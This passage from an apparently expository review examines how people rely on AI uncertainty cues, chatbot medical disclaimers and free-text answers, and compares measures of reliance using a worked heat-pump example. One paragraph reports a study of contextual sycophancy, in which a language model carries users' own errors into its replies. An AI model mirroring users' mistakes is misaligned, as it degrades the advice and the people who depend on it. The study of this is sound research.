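Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its score. On average, people began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they treated a score of 50% as if it meant 65%, and a score of 90% as about 89%. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome. A confident answer that turns out wrong lowers both. In the reversed condition, people had to learn a negative w, and those who failed ended with w close to zero, which means they largely ignored the score.

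When an AI gives a numerical score, the user chooses the alarm threshold. The experiment suggests that people can find a good one even if the scores are consistently too high or too low. But chatbot users seldom learn immediately whether an answer was correct. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Finally, the AI's bias was the same on every trial. If a chatbot is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a correction learned on one kind could mislead users on the other.

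### What people do with text that has no highlight

The studies of highlights provide good evidence of compliance but very little evidence about unmarked errors. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars using the ratio of cargo space to length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, one pair included a car whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong. On that pair, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI, which gave no warning.

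In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool that differed between groups only in its highlighting. One group saw no highlights, another saw red on any number to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green on the other numbers. On the task where the AI often made a mistake, accuracy was 26% without highlights, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

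People improved mainly by asking follow-up questions. Among those whose first query covered the whole comparison, 2 of 19 without highlights asked a useful follow-up question on this task, compared with 15 of 31 with highlights. On the previous task, where the AI's answer was usually right, the figures were 2 of 19 and 5 of 24. Highlighting didn't seem to make people check correct answers less, but people without highlights checked so rarely that the rate could hardly have fallen.

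Spatharioti and colleagues designed the difficult task so that wrong numbers would normally be red. Their main results do not separately measure how people handled wrong numbers that the highlighting missed.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight in AI-written code, in a study of 30 programmers. Highlighting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model had been least likely to generate was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers could work faster and make more targeted edits when the highlights marked the tokens they were most likely to edit.

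A token with a low generation probability isn't necessarily wrong. A model might split its probability between "total" and "sum" as a variable name when either would work, and assign high probability to a line that contains a bug. As the 20-claim example shows, people are worse off trusting unmarked text when highlights have little to do with errors. The study's main results cover time, edits and preference, but not how many errors programmers left in unmarked code. Their more targeted edits could mean they wasted less effort or read the rest of the code less carefully.

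Villavicencio and colleagues compared several levels of detail in uncertainty information. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the answer's reasoning with a score for each step. The fourth group saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty.

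| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the shaded words significantly changed how often people agreed with the answers. People who saw them agreed somewhat more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. They may have taken the lightly shaded and unshaded words as confirmed, which would be reliance on silence. But the researchers scored only the final yes-or-no decision, not errors in unshaded words, so the result can't confirm this.

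By contrast, people who saw the step-by-step scores opened the answer's links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and also ran fewer web searches. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. That suggests the diagram itself may have discouraged checking, whatever scores it showed. No group saw the diagram without scores, so the experiment can't separate the diagram's effect from that of the scores.

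Researchers could measure reliance on unmarked text by planting errors, as they could for code reviews that raise no flags. Two groups would get the same answers, with errors in some claims the model flags as uncertain and some it doesn't, but only one group would see the flags highlighted. Participants would need to mark every claim they doubt, rather than accept or reject the whole answer.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

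In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 model's answers to the medical questions and 0.97% of the 2025 models' answers.

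The decline is real on this definition, but the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also ran every model between February and April 2025, so they compared generations of models rather than what users saw each year.

For images, they report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their own results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very few, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average across the four models is about 10%, so the rate seems to have fallen by roughly half.

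The definition also leaves out advice to see a doctor. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues collected four models' answers to real patients' questions for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but 89% of its answers here explicitly told the patient to see a doctor, some of them urgently. The patients in this study described undiagnosed symptoms, which may also have prompted more referrals than general medical questions would.

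Results for somewhat newer models depend on the type of question. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers on every text question and on no question with images. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found very low rates on images for the later versions of the same model.

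The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model adds a caution. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, the share of GPT-4o's answers about Kawasaki disease that included one ranged from 1.3% to around 70%, depending on the style of prompt.

A missing disclaimer may reflect the model, the topic, the prompt or the presence of an image. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. This difference is not evidence that its drug advice was more reliable.

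Models also tend to give more disclaimers and stronger referrals when the medical problem is more serious, but the seriousness of the problem is a different hazard from an error in the answer. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones, and Reis and colleagues found stronger referrals for more urgent cases. Patients can learn something from a strong referral about how urgently they need care, but its absence doesn't show that the rest of the answer is correct. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional cases, found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 gave disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

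The 2025 models attached disclaimers to so few text answers that users could infer almost nothing from a missing one, even if the disclaimers were perfectly placed. It is less clear how much protection users have lost. *But it sounded confident*, a study of people's medical decisions, found only a modest and inconsistent association between disclaimers and willingness to seek a second opinion. Disclaimers didn't increase that willingness in a low-risk scenario about a rash.

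Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). This gives some support to anyone who concludes from the decline in disclaimers that chatbots no longer need them. But the correlation is across models, so a patient can't use it to judge whether a particular answer without a disclaimer is right.

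## Where generated text does not fit the alarm model

Many experiments on hedges and highlights used questions with one right answer, such as yes-or-no medical questions. Chatbots also answer open-ended questions. Suppose a homeowner asks whether to replace an old gas boiler with a heat pump. The chatbot makes ten factual claims, including the price of a pump, the size of a government grant and the installation time. It hedges only once, when it concludes that a heat pump is "probably" the better choice.

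### One answer and five conditions

The alarm model requires a defined hazard, a defined unit of judgement, an examination of every unit, a default action when the system flags nothing, and a way to discover misses. A chatbot's answer does not clearly meet any of these requirements.

The word "probably" doesn't identify a hazard. The price could be false, or the grant information could be outdated because the government ended the grant last month. The answer could also be incomplete because it doesn't mention that the house needs larger radiators, or unsuited to a homeowner who plans to sell next year. Even if every claim is true, the recommendation could be bad. The same answer could be sound for one homeowner but count as a miss for her neighbour. Raees and Papangelis note that generated output often has no fixed ground truth and that its value can differ between groups of users.

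The unit of judgement is unclear too. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of such answers contain an error. That share would be 5% if errors always occurred together, and 50% if no answer ever contained more than one. The recommendation may also depend on only a few of the claims. If it depends on three, and errors are independent, at least one of the three is wrong 14% of the time.

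Suppose only the grant figure is wrong, and a heat pump is still the better choice. A researcher who scores whole answers would count "probably" as a hit, because the answer contains an error. One who scores recommendations would count it as a false alarm, because the recommendation is right. One who scores individual claims would count the grant figure as a miss, because it has no hedge.

The answer doesn't show which claims the system checked. It may have looked up the grant on a government website and produced the other nine claims from the model's training, but all ten appear in the same confident prose. A developer can reread a line of code that drew no comment, but if the chatbot omits a sentence about radiators, the homeowner has nothing to go back to. Counting omissions as misses would first require a list of everything the answer should cover.

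A payment goes through by default, but a person who asks a language model about heating may have no default action. Without the model's answer, one homeowner would have kept the boiler, another would have called an installer, and a third was only curious.

Misses may never be discovered either. A homeowner who buys the pump will see next winter's electricity bill, but not the bill she would have had with a new boiler.

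### Advice and silence in the same answer

Better definitions could ease some of these problems, but the more basic problem of measuring compliance and reliance separately would remain. Pilots with an ice detector respond to a lit lamp on some occasions and an unlit one on others, so a researcher can measure each response on its own. The homeowner's answer contains advice to buy a heat pump along with nine or ten claims that carry no warning. If she buys the pump, she is acting on the advice and trusting the unflagged claims at the same time.

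One hazard is that the old boiler is the wrong heating for the house, and the other is that the answer is wrong. The recommendation works as a flag for the first, and the unhedged claims are silence about the second. Buying the pump is compliance with respect to the first hazard. It is also reliance with respect to the second if she skips her usual checks, but the purchase looks the same whether or not she skips them.

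Suppose 40 of 100 homeowners would choose a heat pump unaided, and 70 choose one after reading a language model's answer recommending one. The rise of 30 doesn't measure compliance alone, because some of those homeowners may have changed their minds only because nothing in the answer sounded doubtful. It also leaves out reliance that doesn't change the choice. For example, a homeowner who already wanted a heat pump might cancel an installer's visit because the answer seemed to settle the matter.

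Researchers could record what people check as well as what they choose. This would help, but a homeowner may skip a check because the recommendation was persuasive, not because a warning was missing. Removing the recommendation to test this would produce a different answer, and researchers could change the absence of a warning only by adding one.

A better experiment would give everyone the same unmarked answer and vary what they know about the chatbot. One group would learn that it marks doubtful claims, and the other that it never does. If the first group checked the answer less, the difference would be an effect of silence. This would separate the effect of silence from the effect of the text on average across groups, but not within one person's decision.

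*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides acceptance in another way, measuring separately how often participants followed an AI's advice, used its explanations and used the underlying evidence. People who reported relying more on the system tended to follow its advice more (r = .43) and use its explanations somewhat more (r = .26), but they tended to use the evidence less. Accepting advice after reading the evidence is quite different from accepting it on sight, but these measures don't show whether people who did either would have checked more carefully after a warning.

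### What the user brings to the answer

An ice detector monitors the same spot whatever the pilot thinks, but what a chatbot's answer covers depends on what the user asks. "Should I get a heat pump?" and "What goes wrong with heat pumps in old houses?" may produce different claims about the same house. If the answer to the first question doesn't mention radiators, the omission may be due to the question rather than to any assessment that the radiators are adequate.

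The user can also introduce errors. If the homeowner wrongly says her house is well insulated, the chatbot may base its recommendation on that. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people working through a problem with a language model. When users' errors carried over into the model's replies, both the AI's feedback and the users' final performance were worse. Training in prompting and AI literacy made the model less likely to mirror users' wrong rankings directly but didn't stop errors from carrying over. Because the chatbot may repeat the homeowner's mistake, the lack of a warning should reassure her less than it would from a system that had inspected the house.

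Follow-up questions complicate the count further. If the homeowner asks about noise, the chatbot may add four claims, withdraw one and change "probably" to "possibly". A researcher then has to decide which version to count as the system's output. Asking a follow-up question is also a way of checking the first answer, but it relies on the same chatbot.

An AI's errors on one subject can affect how much people trust it on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a useful rule for the easy crop but had to work out the complex one themselves. They could hand either prediction to an AI without seeing its answer. The table compares groups in which the AI was as accurate as possible on the crop shown and either did or did not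 make systematic errors on the other crop.

| Prediction handed over | Random variation in water needs | AI accurate on both crops | AI made errors on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crop | Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop | Large and occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Complex crop | Small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Complex crop | Large and occasional | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the complex crop made people less willing to delegate the easy one. Errors on the easy crop did not significantly affect people's willingness to delegate the complex one in one setting and increased it in the other, which the researchers had not expected.

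Participants had already seen 20 examples and done 10 practice rounds that showed the AI's accuracy on each crop, so they should have learned little from its errors on the other crop. The homeowner has no such record of the chatbot's accuracy on each topic. If she finds an error in the chatbot's answer about the grant, she has some reason to doubt the price too, since the same model produced both. So her response to an unmarked claim may depend on errors she has found elsewhere, which a predictive value for that kind of claim won't reflect.

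In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) looked for the same effect with a writing assistant that was generally weaker in Spanish than in English. Sixteen bilingual writers produced a charity advertisement in English and then one in Spanish, and another 16 worked in the opposite order. For the English advertisement, the English-first group used the drafting feature 28 times and the Spanish-first group used it 10 times (p = .04). But the English-first group also used it more for the Spanish advertisement than the Spanish-first group did. With groups this small, a few heavy users in one group could have produced the whole pattern.

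### Graded alarms

One reply to these difficulties is that an alarm doesn't have to be binary. A chatbot could label each claim "well supported", "less certain" or "doubtful". Suppose it does so for 100 answers like the homeowner's.

| Label | Claims | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Less certain | 300 | 14 | 5% |
| Doubtful | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

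Graded labels, like a numerical score, let a reader choose the threshold for checking a claim. If she checks only the doubtful claims, she makes one check per answer on average and can catch 60% of the errors. If she also checks the less certain ones, she makes four checks and can catch 88%.

Labels also restore the unit of judgement, because each claim has its own. Researchers could compare how often people check claims with each label against how often they check the same claims without labels. Plotting the results by label would give a curve rather than one figure for compliance and another for reliance. A "less certain" claim is about as likely to be wrong as the average claim, so that label barely works as either a flag or an all-clear.

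Graded labels don't solve the problem of separating advice from silence, however, because "well supported" both encourages the reader to accept a claim and discourages her from checking it. The labels also don't show whether the text has left anything out, or whether the ten claims justify the recommendation.

### Separate claim checkers

A separate program could split the answer into claims, compare each with outside sources and flag those it can't confirm. This would fit the alarm model more closely. The unit would be the claim, the hazard would be a lack of support in the sources, and the checker could list which claims it examined. The advice and the warning would also come from different systems. As with highlights, researchers could measure compliance and reliance by showing the same answer with and without the checker's marks.

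Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. Then 46% of the claims it flags are wrong (its PPV), and 98.9% of the claims it doesn't flag are right (its NPV). It flags at least one claim in about 60% of ten-claim answers. All ten claims are right in about 90% of the answers with no flags, compared with 60% of all answers. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the checker doesn't share the chatbot's mistakes. If both systems depend on the same outdated web page, the checker will confirm the old grant.

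The checker can't flag omissions. If one answer in five leaves out something essential, and such omissions are equally common in accurate and inaccurate answers, only 72% of the answers with no flags are both accurate and complete (0.9 × 0.8). The homeowner may still take ten confirmed claims as support for the recommendation, though the checker never assessed whether they support it or whether the advice suits someone who is about to move.

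Dividing advice into parts can also make people less likely to correct the AI when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this effect when it compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice based on each type of input. The separate parts were advice rather than warnings about errors, so the study didn't test a claim checker. But it gives designers a reason to test whether seeing several confirmed claims makes people less critical of a bad conclusion.

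### Other measures of AI use

Researchers who study AI advice have measures that don't depend on flags and silence. These measures differ in what they assess and in what a researcher needs to know to use them.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | How often does the AI change people's choices? | Each person's choice before and after |
| Weight of advice | How far does the AI move an estimate? | A number before and after, and a number from the AI |
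| Appropriate reliance | Do people accept right advice and reject wrong advice? | Choices before and after, and the right choice |
| Guo and colleagues' measure | Do people follow the AI too much or too little, or in the wrong cases? | All of these choices, and the information people had |
| Compliance and reliance | How do a warning and its absence change what people do? | Cases with and without warnings, and an unaided baseline |

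Suppose the 100 homeowners choose before they read the chatbot's answer, and 40 want a heat pump and 60 want a new boiler. After reading, the 40 keep their choice and 30 of the 60 switch, so the switch fraction is 30/60, or 50%. The fraction leaves out the 40 who already agreed with the chatbot, including any who cancelled an installer's visit.

Weight of advice applies to the price:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

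If a homeowner first guesses £8,000, the chatbot says £12,000 and she settles on £11,000, the weight is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction.) A high weight isn't necessarily good or bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a study in which people estimated the contents of jars, points out that the quality of numerical advice depends on the person's first guess. One jar held 856 jellybeans. Advice of 600 would be wrong, but it would help someone who had guessed 300.

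Appropriate reliance brings in the right choice. Here "reliance" has its broad AI sense of accepting advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition, agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but says the literature doesn't define the term well. One version uses two rates:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

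Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a heat pump would be better for 40 of the 60 who wanted a boiler, and 24 of those 40 switch. Of the other 20, 6 switch and 14 rightly refuse. Relative AI reliance is then 24 out of 40, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

Researchers need both rates because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The confidence intervals ran from about 0 to 33 points for the gain and from 1 to 25 for the loss, so the size of both effects is very uncertain.

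The two rates can look like compliance and reliance, but they sort cases by whether the AI was right instead of by whether the system gave a warning. When people decide, they can see whether there was a warning but not whether the AI was right.

Judging people by the outcome can also be unfair. A homeowner who follows advice with a 90% chance of being right has decided sensibly even if the advice turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal chooser who makes the best use of the available information. Its "reliance level" is the chance that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, the same measure as the switch fraction. The paper adds a way to divide the resulting loss.

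Suppose 40 of the 60 homes are well insulated and the chatbot is right about 36 of them. The other 20 are draughty and it is right about 4. An ideal chooser would follow the chatbot in the well-insulated homes and keep to a boiler in the draughty ones, making 36 + 16 = 52 right choices. The homeowners made 24 + 14 = 38 right choices, 14 fewer than the ideal chooser.

The ideal chooser followed the chatbot 40 times, the homeowners only 30. If the ideal chooser could follow it only 30 times, all in well-insulated homes, it would make 44 right choices: 27 in those homes, 1 in the other ten well-insulated homes and 16 in the draughty ones. The homeowners therefore lost 8 right choices (52 − 44) by following the chatbot too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 6 (44 − 38) by following it in the wrong homes, which they call discrimination loss. More trust could reduce the reliance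 loss, but to reduce the discrimination loss, homeowners would have to understand that insulation matters.

Researchers in an earlier experiment on law-school admission questions had suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues applied the distinction to that experiment and found that people did follow the AI more than the ideal chooser would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

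The method is harder to use with generated text. When every answer is different, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right when it gives a particular answer, so they have to estimate upper and lower bounds on the ideal chooser's score.

All four measures of advice use require people to answer before they see the AI's response, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Bo and colleagues used this order so that participants would engage with the task, and they warn that showing advice immediately can make over-reliance artificially high. But a homeowner who goes straight to a chatbot has no first choice to record. Asking her for one makes her do some thinking she might otherwise have skipped, and skipping that thinking is part of reliance in Meyer's sense.

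Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) identify another limit in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Measures of reliance in the AI sense assume that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, but a conversation can lead to an answer that neither proposed. The homeowner might decide to insulate the loft and keep the old boiler for two more years. A switch fraction would record only that she didn't take the chatbot's advice, although its answer may have prompted her plan.

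For longer writing, Biswas and colleagues measured how closely the final text resembled the assistant's drafts, giving longer drafts more weight. This measure accounts for people who keep half a paragraph and rewrite the rest, but it can't show whether they checked the half they kept.

### Choosing a measure

If a system warns about some cases and not others, researchers should measure compliance and reliance against an unaided baseline. If it always gives advice, they should use weight of advice for numerical answers and the switch fraction for choices between fixed options. When they know the right choice, they can also report the two appropriate-reliance rates, or use Guo and colleagues' method to find out why people lost accuracy. For a free-text answer like the homeowner's, they should first decide which claims and omissions count as errors, then record both what people check and what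 they finally do.
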